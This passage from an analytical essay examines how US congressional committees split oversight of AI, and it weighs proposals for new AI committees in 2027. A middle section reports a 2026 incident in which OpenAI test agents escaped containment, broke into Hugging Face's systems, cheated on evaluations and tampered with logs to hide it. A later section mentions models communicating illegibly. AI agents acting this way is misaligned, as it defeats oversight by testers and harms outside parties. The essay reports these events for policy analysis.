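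Hearings are a second measure, and at least eight House and six Senate committees held one on AI in 2025 or 2026. The House committees were Education and Workforce, Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Homeland Security, House Administration, Judiciary, Oversight, and Science. The Senate committees were Banking, Commerce, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security, Judiciary, and the committee on health, education and labour. The count draws on *Hearings*, an online tracker with partial coverage, which lists congressional meetings from March 2025 to May 2026 that have AI in the title or in the panel's name. It excludes listed meetings unrelated to AI, such as one on enlarging the Supreme Court, which was listed because a House Judiciary subcommittee has AI in its name. It also includes hearings that committees, reporters and law firms recorded elsewhere.

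The true number of committees is probably higher, because the Armed Services and Intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session. *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, put it at almost every committee in Congress. *AI Hearings* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, recorded four AI hearings in one week of September 2025.

Four of the 14 committees that held hearings do not appear in the institute's guide. The two lists together include ten House and nine Senate committees, and adding the two Appropriations committees brings the total to 21. The Atlantic Council counted 20 for DHS, also including Appropriations.

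The two totals measure somewhat different things, though. The House Administration Committee is counted only because of a June 2026 hearing, announced in *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), on how Congress's own researchers might use AI. The House education committee held six hearings between January and April 2026 on preparing students and workers for AI. Committees like these are examining how AI will affect subjects they already oversee, whereas the DHS committees had authority over parts of one department.

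### Who handles it in the executive branch

The government's main technical body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models and works on standards. It opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Committees in both chambers of Congress have approved bills to establish it, or a similar body, in law. The 2026 spending package allowed it up to $10 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

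Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before their release. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues complained that the administration had treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and by unclear standards (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators had to address their letter to six officials: the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, and the White House chief of staff, science adviser and cyber director (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

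On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

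The Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that, five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Congress created Clayton's post in 2004 on the 9/11 Commission's advice. The intelligence committees have the clearest claim to oversee Clayton, while Senate Commerce and House Science oversee the Commerce Department's centre. Any committee can hold a hearing on the accord, but no committee wrote its terms, and none can change them unless Congress passes a law.

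### One incident, three committees

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity panel responded first. Its Republican chair, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members in a letter complaining that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). They wrote as individual members and could not compel an answer.

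In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation after OpenAI published its own findings with many details redacted, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The House Science Committee also got a briefing, and its chair, Brian Babin, issued a statement about it on 15 September, according to a list kept by the committee's Republicans.

Hawley's panel held a public hearing on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the White House accord. The panel belongs to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. AI is not an obvious fit with those subjects, so the hearing illustrates how far a committee's investigations can extend beyond the bills it handles.

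*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

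The public learned a good deal, but mostly from OpenAI's own report and an outside group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to testify. The chair of the full committee can now issue subpoenas without the senior Democrat's consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide, but Liu mentions no subpoena. Several panels asked for briefings and none did a resource-intensive inquiry, as Gailmard's free-riding model would predict. But one would expect the same from busy committees in the first two months, so the case supports the model only weakly.

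Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged strict liability for serious harm, which would make a developer responsible without proof of intent. A liability bill would probably go to a different committee, most likely Judiciary or Commerce.

### One bill, two committees

The main House bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, would set up federal oversight of the most capable AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a risk-based national framework and part of a larger package called the Great American AI Act.

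The House sent the bill to Energy and Commerce as the primary committee and to Science as the secondary one, with the Speaker to set the deadline later. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that day. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress opens, unless the current Congress passes it first.

Two committees is a small number for an AI bill. A bill that Michael Baumgartner of Washington state introduced in September 2025 went to twelve House committees, including Small Business and Veterans' Affairs, according to the legislation tracker congress.wiki. It has not advanced since.

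The wording probably explains much of the difference. The FRONTIER Act's stated purpose is to oversee frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which points to Energy and Commerce, much as David King described in *Turf Wars*. A bill about a few very capable models can also touch fewer committees' subjects than a bill about AI in general. But both bills have stalled, so a short list of committees was evidently not enough to keep a bill moving.

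### Attempts to give AI a home

The House has come closest to a central AI body with a temporary bipartisan task force in 2024. Obernolte led the task force, which published a legislative roadmap that December but could not handle bills.

Obernolte then wanted something stronger. In February 2025 he told Axios that he was pushing for a select committee on AI and that existing committees were objecting because they feared it would "steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied was the aim. He said he did not mind if its bills went to two or three other committees, so long as there was a "nucleus" to get them started.

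Congress finished 2026 without such a committee. Obernolte has continued to work from the House Science subcommittee he chairs, which held its latest AI hearing, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), on 1 December.

In December 2025 the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, accused Republicans of abandoning the task force and set up a commission for House Democrats only. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Rep. Lofgren's office, names three co-chairs: Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. It also gives the title of co-chair to Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce. This gave the two committees with the most to lose a place in the commission, which is one way to avoid the objections Obernolte met. The commission has no power over bills, and Democrats were in the minority when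 it was set up.

Even so, the commission has affected legislation. Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The commission publicly opposed it the same day, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself and would have its own framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year.

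The idea of a dedicated committee has returned since the autumn. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, for example, wrote to the candidates for Senate Democratic leader asking them to consider a select committee (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

### Five predictions

If AI oversight follows the same path as homeland security oversight, we should expect the panels that oversee AI to multiply, older committees to resist a new one, Congress to pass no comprehensive law, the White House to make the policy, and some risks to have no overseer.

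By a simple count, AI fits the prediction about panels. Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Two House subcommittees, one under Judiciary and one under Financial Services, now have AI in their names. This is a sharper rise than DHS ever saw, because the number of panels overseeing the department has hardly changed since 2004.

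However, a bigger subject naturally draws more hearings, so a better sign of fragmentation would be committees repeating each other's work. A researcher at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, testified at three House hearings in three months, but on three different subjects: competition with China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI. On 17 December 2025 Energy and Commerce held a hearing on AI and biological threats. The Homeland Security Committee had planned one for the same day on AI and hacking, according to its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Those two topics also barely overlapped.

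Committees have sometimes worked together. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China select committee began a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in April 2026, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). When Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, three House committees (Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and the China committee) had already booked a joint interview with him for 1 December. But the Senate Banking Committee had its own hearing two days later, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of duplication, with three committees questioning the same company about the same event.

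Obernolte's remark is limited evidence of resistance from older committees, because he was an advocate describing opponents he did not name. If his account is right, though, chairs objected to a body that would have left every bill with the existing committees. That would be a stronger reaction than homeland security provoked in 2003, when the House set up a select committee that could handle bills.

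In June 2026 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, not Obernolte, for AI legislation. This may have been about jurisdiction, or Scalise may simply have disliked the draft. Committee chairs can cooperate on AI, though. In March the heads of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science joined the Speaker and Scalise in promising to act on a White House plan for a national AI law, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Older committees may be willing to share authority over AI with each other but not with a new committee.

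Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as predicted. Members have instead produced competing plans. The FRONTIER Act is one, and the Democratic commission has promised a framework. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the major AI companies. The House was in a similar position over cybersecurity in 2012.

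But Congress passes comprehensive laws on very few subjects, so this prediction would have been safe for almost any subject. Piecemeal bills have made some progress, as they did for DHS. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in one day in June 2026, on matters such as education and federal data, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). The time has also been short, given that the European Parliament needed almost three years for its AI Act.

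The White House has made most federal AI policy. In 2025 Trump reversed earlier directives, published an action plan with three executive orders, and ordered a national science programme built on AI. The voluntary review, the accord and Clayton's task force followed in 2026. When House leaders promised a national law, they called the administration's framework a roadmap for Congress.

Having so many overseers might have contributed to this, given the modest effect Clinton and colleagues found. In 2025 and 2026, though, the president's party also controlled both chambers, so Republican chairs may have been content to let Trump lead. Congress did refuse him once, in July 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large spending bill. That December Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws anyway. This is close to Slade Gorton's complaint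 about DHS, since the president could pursue by order an aim that Congress had declined to put into law, although the Senate had taken a clear position.

The prediction that some risks will have no overseer is ambiguous, because an overseer can be a committee that looks at a risk or a law that controls it. Committees have looked at most of the obvious dangers. But Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), written after the Hugging Face incident, states that companies build frontier AI without binding federal standards for safety or security. Public Citizen is an advocacy group, but the administration's reliance on voluntary review and commitments also suggests that such standards are missing.

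Biological risk is a case of failure to legislate rather than "underlap" in Good Authority's sense. In December 2025 a witness, Dr Pannu, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Congress would have to pass a law to require companies nationwide to screen orders for synthetic genes, so that nobody could buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus unchecked. Pannu was answering a question about a presidential order from that May, which also called for such a law (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). The committee had authority over the subject, had noticed the gap and had been told how to fill it.

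Unreported incidents fit that term better, because committees cannot ask about incidents they don't know about. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's panel, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents with AI agents had occurred, since companies may never report many of them.

Military and intelligence uses may be another case. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the United States conducts offensive cyber operations under two legal authorities, one military and one for intelligence. Different committees hear about an operation depending on which authority it uses, and none sees a record of each decision to deploy an autonomous system, so part of the subject goes uncovered even though several committees share it.

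Malik and colleagues' case studies offer thin evidence because they had to reconstruct secret operations from public sources. One case was Russian, one was Chinese, and the third, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, came before modern AI. The statutes support their argument better than the cases do.

### Where the comparison breaks

Much of the case against divided oversight of DHS was about the burden on the department, which had to answer letters, prepare for hearings and give up the secretary's time. AI has no equivalent department. The closest is the Commerce Department's AI centre, whose maximum funding for 2026 is only about what DHS spent on answering Congress in 2009. Questions from dozens of congressional panels would burden such a small agency far more than they did DHS, but so far the panels have mostly questioned companies, and no official has publicly complained of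 such a burden.

Committees also have few ways to make a private company do anything without a subpoena or a new law. An agency head who ignores a committee risks next year's budget, and a nominee who offends senators may not be confirmed, but Altman could decline an invitation to testify and risk little beyond bad publicity. Extra investigators may therefore be more useful for AI than for DHS, since each one is another chance that somebody will insist on an answer.

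Deadlock also affects homeland security and AI differently. When committees block each other's bills on DHS, the department keeps operating under existing laws, which give it duties as well as powers. A similar deadlock over frontier AI leaves companies mostly to decide for themselves, subject to state law and their own promises.

AI's reach across the economy also makes a single committee less plausible. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI pornography using real people's likenesses, and a third about military systems that might refuse to use lethal force on moral grounds. Three different committees would normally handle these concerns. It would make little sense to put one small panel in charge of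 both the armed forces' use of AI and the rules on fake images just because they involve the same technology. The strongest candidates for consolidation are questions that belong to no particular sector, such as how companies test and contain their most capable models.

State governments have also filled part of the gap. They passed a record number of AI laws in 2025, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. California, where OpenAI and several rivals are based, therefore has one of the pieces Kim identifies as missing. The day before Hawley's hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. State lawmakers had no comparable role in border security or airport screening.

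AI also changes faster than congressional committees do. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked at the September hearing how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model the year before. Hobbhahn also thought the leading laboratories could build fully automated AI researchers within two years, which is the length of one Congress. A delay like the one over DHS's cybersecurity agency would mean that Congress wrote laws for AI systems that companies had already replaced.

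### Other reasons Congress has not acted

The dispute over state laws has done at least as much as committee boundaries to block a federal law. Companies and many Republicans want a single national standard. Opponents fear that Congress would cancel the state rules and put little in their place. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, all opposed the three-year override in the June draft. The dispute also divides both parties. Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the draft, but the Democratic commission rejected it. Scalise supported overriding state laws but did not back Obernolte's version.

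Fear of China adds to the reluctance. At Hawley's hearing Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". But Gallego doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. None of these arguments concerned which committee should be in charge.

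Lobbying is harder to assess. Industry supplied 37 per cent of the witnesses at AI hearings in 2025, nearly three times its share in 2017, while academics supplied 15 per cent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for industry influence in six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 by classifying the witnesses and studying what speakers took for granted about AI. This method can show whose view dominated a hearing, but not that the view killed a bill. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license sophisticated AI during that period, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

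Nobody has measured whether having many committees helps or hinders the companies that lobby on AI.

The order of events in 2026 suggests that committee boundaries were not the first obstacle. Labour unions, civil liberties groups and the Democratic commission all turned against the Obernolte-Trahan draft in early June, seven weeks before the House referred the FRONTIER Act to any committee. In 2025 the Senate rejected the ban on state regulation in a vote on a spending bill, where committee referral hardly mattered. Fragmentation would be easier to blame if the two parties settled their dispute over state laws and the bill then stalled in Energy and Commerce while the chairs argued about who should write which part. DHS bills that nearly everyone supported stalled in this way, but AI legislation has not yet reached that stage.

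## What would the AI committees proposed for 2027 change?

In the second half of 2026, five Democratic senators, a think tank and a former Commerce Department official proposed new bodies to deal with AI. Most would hold hearings or write recommendations while existing committees kept their power over legislation, so each would add an overseer of AI in Congress without replacing any. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants to go much further and give a joint House-Senate committee power over legislation.

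### Senate select committees

On 28 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico urged John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Luján thinks Congress needs a dedicated institution because its laws and oversight are not keeping up with the technology, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). The committee would coordinate AI policy, which might have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, when three committees separately questioned OpenAI about it. But a select committee can usually only ask other chairs to cooperate, and the DHS memoranda suggest that chairs promise little when nobody can hold them to it.

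Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent the same two leaders a more detailed plan, which his office described in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. His committee would start work at the beginning of the next Congress, have subpoena power, and recommend legislation. The letter followed a Wall Street Journal report that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and warned that companies were rushing to build AI that can improve itself.

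Gallego wants both parties represented in the committee's membership and leadership. If two co-chairs both had to approve each subpoena, either party could protect a witness it liked, but if one chair could issue subpoenas alone, the shared leadership would be largely ceremonial. Sam Altman's refusal to testify in September shows why an AI committee would need subpoena power it can use.

Gallego's committee would also have a very broad remit. He wants it to examine national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy demand, and to study how the United States can keep its lead in AI. That list overlaps with the work of most of the 21 committees with a connection to AI. A committee that only investigates could manage this range, but one that tried to take bills on all these subjects from other panels would have no hope of succeeding.

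John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more tentative. On 19 November he wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats, and asked them to "consider" a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up. The letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) describes a panel that could "complement" the other relevant committees, but does not specify its jurisdiction, subpoena power, budget or end date. Hickenlooper was more specific about policy. He wants outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for companies, and he suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

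Hickenlooper also wrote that the committee would keep attention on AI, "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". This argument may persuade a Democratic leader, but it gives Republicans a reason to vote against the committee and to close it when they next control the Senate. Republicans closed both House climate committees after winning control of the House.

### Joint committees

Van Hollen, who represents Maryland, favours a joint committee of the House and Senate. He has put AI at the centre of his campaign against Schumer, and he also wants mandatory safeguards, liability for companies whose products cause harm, and new procedures to keep bills that powerful companies oppose from stalling indefinitely (Popli, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, 2026).

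The change to floor procedure might do more than the committee. The 2018 bill to reauthorise DHS cleared its one Senate committee but never got a floor vote, so a better committee system would not have helped it. Faster floor procedure might have, though it would also make it easier to pass bills that Van Hollen opposes.

Slotkin announced her plan in an interview with TIME on 6 December. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) describes a bipartisan committee on AI safety, with members from both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Slotkin wants it to have the power to pass laws. No committee can pass laws alone, so she presumably means the atomic energy committee's power to receive the bills in its field and send the same text to the House and Senate floors.

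Democrats will control both chambers in January. If Slotkin also copied the old committee's limits on party seats, they would have ten seats to the Republicans' eight, and one Democrat voting with the Republicans would produce a tie. This would force the committee to seek agreement, but might also mean that it reports nothing.

The largest difference from 1946 is that other committees now have a lot of jurisdiction to lose. The House's main bill on frontier AI is already with Energy and Commerce and with Science, and their chairs would have to give up the subject. Limiting the new committee to AI safety would reduce the loss, since Judiciary could keep jurisdiction over fake images and Armed Services over weapons. But the boundary would still be hard to draw. For example, Slotkin also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, and chip exports fall under Senate Banking and House Foreign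 Affairs.

Her committee might also start with a strong view. In the same interview, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models and building data centres. The atomic energy committee wanted more reactors and was slow to hear from safety critics. A committee full of members who want a pause could be just as slow to hear from opponents of a pause. This is a reason to choose members with different opinions and to let other committees keep investigating.

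The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposes a narrower subject. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) concerns automated AI research, meaning AI systems developing better AI systems. It considers the danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Automated AI research is the closest match to atomic energy in 1945, because no committee has handled it for long and no chair would lose much at first. But a law on it would probably have to cover how companies test and contain their models, which is the subject of the FRONTIER Act. The dispute with the older committees might come only later, when the new one had a bill ready.

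Congress can give a joint select committee real power over a bill if it does so in advance. In August 2011 it created one to reduce the federal deficit, with six members from each chamber, split evenly between the parties. Any plan that a majority of the twelve approved would have received a vote in the House and the Senate, with no amendments and no need for 60 senators to end debate. Disagreement between the parties kept the committee from approving a plan by its November deadline, even though Congress had removed most of the obstacles that committees and Senate rules create. An AI committee with the same powers would still have to settle whether federal law should override state law.

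### A commission instead

Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress who previously advised the commerce secretary, proposes that Congress set up a bipartisan commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). Its members would include leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, public interest groups, independent experts and people from the private sector, including AI developers. The commission would publish a first report within six months. Some steps, such as a government safety review, would not wait for that report.

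Baird wants the commission to answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and which capabilities does it need to build? The Commerce Department's AI centre sits inside an agency that develops agreed standards and cannot regulate.
- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information, so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
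- Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

None of these questions is about how Congress should organise its own committees. The commission could raise the subject, but Congress mostly ignored what the 9/11 and Solarium commissions recommended on it.

Baird's evidence that a commission can work fast comes from the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. Markle convened a national security task force in April 2002. By her account, the task force had a blueprint for sharing intelligence within six months, and agencies began to follow it before the 9/11 Commission took up the task force's findings. But Markle was a private foundation and chose the task force's members itself. The 9/11 Commission had to satisfy both parties and took about 20 months. Baird's commission would include sitting politicians and AI companies, whose disagreements are a large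 part of the problem, so six months looks optimistic.

The article appeared on 23 October, and Baird wanted Congress to be ready to act by spring. If Congress created the commission in January and the commission met its deadline, the first report would arrive in July.

### What existing committees would lose

The table compares the seven proposals. Italics mark terms the sponsor has not announced. For these, the table gives the usual terms for that type of body, or those of the 1946 committee that Slotkin has taken as a model.

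| Proposal | Chambers | Could it send bills to the floor? | Subpoenas | Duration | Loss to existing committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luján | Senate | *Usually not* | *Depends on the founding resolution* | *Usually temporary* | *None* |
| Gallego | Senate | It would recommend legislation | Yes | From January 2027, no end date given | None named |
| Hickenlooper | Senate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named |
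| Van Hollen | Both | *Depends on the founding resolution* | *Depends on the founding resolution* | *Often permanent* | *Depends on its powers over bills* |
| Slotkin | Both | Yes | *Yes* | *Permanent* | Bills on AI safety |
| Center for American Progress | Both | *Only if Congress grants it* | *Depends on the founding resolution* | *Temporary* | *Little at first* |
| Baird | Neither, though members of Congress would sit on it | No | Not stated | First report after six months | None |

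Hickenlooper asks for "resources" without giving a figure, and neither Gallego's announcement nor Baird's article mentions a budget or staff size. This is a serious omission for a technical subject. The atomic energy committee could not have questioned the agency's engineers without its large expert staff.

Earlier consolidations passed when the committees losing jurisdiction received something in return or had little to lose. The three proposed Senate select committees meet this condition because they would take no jurisdiction from existing committees. That also means they would consolidate nothing and would add to the number of panels overseeing AI. Their best precedent is the House China committee and its TikTok bill. Gallego's version is the most promising because it would have subpoena power and an explicit mandate to produce legislation. It would work much better if Senate leaders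 also promised to bring its recommendations to a vote.

Baird's commission does well for a different reason. The committee leaders with the most to lose would be members and could defend their interests from inside. The commission could also supply finished text for other bills, as the Solarium commission did for the annual defence act. But it couldn't follow up for long, and putting AI developers on it would let them help write their own rules. Congress could reduce that problem by letting companies testify but not vote.

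Slotkin's proposal is the only one that would clearly put a single committee in charge of AI safety bills. It is also the least likely to pass intact, because she has offered nothing to the chairs who would lose those bills. The 1946 and 2003 reorganisations suggest giving the affected committees reserved seats on the new one and letting its members keep their other assignments. Even then, I expect the standing committees would insist on reviewing its bills as well, which would make it much slower. A version limited to automated research and the testing of the most capable models would have a better chance than one covering AI safety in general.

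### Objections from senators

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, thinks moving the issue "makes no sense". He said this while Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly, a debate covered in the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). His objection to Slotkin's plan is reasonable, but it is a poor argument against Hickenlooper's, which moves nothing. Cruz also has a lot of jurisdiction to protect, since his committee oversees both the government's AI centre and the Federal Trade Commission. Ted Stevens was in a similar position in 2004, when he fought to keep TSA. But the AI centre, like TSA then, is only a few years old, so Commerce cannot claim decades of experience with it.

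Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, asked for specifics. Nobody can judge a select committee without knowing whether it can handle bills, who controls its subpoenas and when it ends. But these details are hard to give, because the proposals attract support partly by being vague, and each detail would show some chair what he or she stood to lose. Scott Adler's account of earlier reforms predicts this pattern.

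Incoming chairs worry that a new panel would disrupt work already under way, and some evidence supports them. The atomic energy committee did little in its first three years, and the House China committee was fourteen months old when its leaders introduced the TikTok bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, has already published principles for an AI law, and a new committee would have to hire staff before it could do the same.

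But every pending bill lapses when the new Congress opens, so the chairs have to reintroduce their bills anyway. This makes January the least disruptive time to change which committees get them. New committees can also move quickly when party leaders run them. The law creating DHS was signed about five months after the House set up Dick Armey's select committee.

Another objection is that AI is too broad for one panel. This is true of a panel that handles every bill mentioning AI, which could range from exam cheating to missile defence. The objection is much weaker against a committee with a defined subject, and the Center for American Progress has shown that a sponsor can define that subject. It does not apply to a committee that only holds hearings, although a wide remit might tempt members to choose whichever topic is in the news.

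Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that any of this would help. He argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", he wrote in reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said he would advocate for strong AI laws. If Massie is right, one powerful committee would make lobbying easier, though the present arrangement already suits a company that wants no law.

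Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted AI safety guardrails. This is strong support for a law, but voters have rarely cared which committee writes one, so public opinion will not settle the question either.

### The timetable

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena power. The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress by a simple majority, usually in one package. Democrats could use that package to create an AI committee without Republican votes. A Democratic chair who objected would face the same choice Commerce Republicans faced in 2001.

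The House is therefore the easier place to create an AI committee, yet most of the proposals come from senators. Hakeem Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, is best placed to act. On 23 November he promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of the technology investigations that lawmakers are planning. Existing committees can run such investigations, and the more their chairs announce before January, the less they leave for a new committee to do.

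The Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next, so it has no equivalent opening-day vote. It can create a select committee by resolution at any time, but opponents can insist on a debate that takes 60 votes to end. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats. They would need at least four Republicans, and more if any Democratic chair refused to go along. Reformers would probably use a standing order, as the Senate did in 2004, because ending debate on a formal rules change would take at least eleven Republicans.

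Slotkin's committee would take the most steps to create because both chambers have to agree on the same text. Congress created the atomic energy committee through a law that the president signed. It could create Slotkin's without President Trump's signature by passing a concurrent resolution, which binds only the two chambers, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Slotkin told TIME that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing", which won't help win those votes.

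The contest between Schumer and Van Hollen also matters because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate votes on. Hickenlooper's letter asked both for a "day-one plan" on AI. A leadership race is a good time to ask, since the candidates need votes from the colleagues who want a committee, but a promise to consider one would commit either of them to very little.

Some House members have instead formed a caucus, which doesn't require a House vote. In December, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides wants it to build agreement between the parties on "commonsense guardrails". Like any caucus, it cannot issue subpoenas or send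 bills to the floor.
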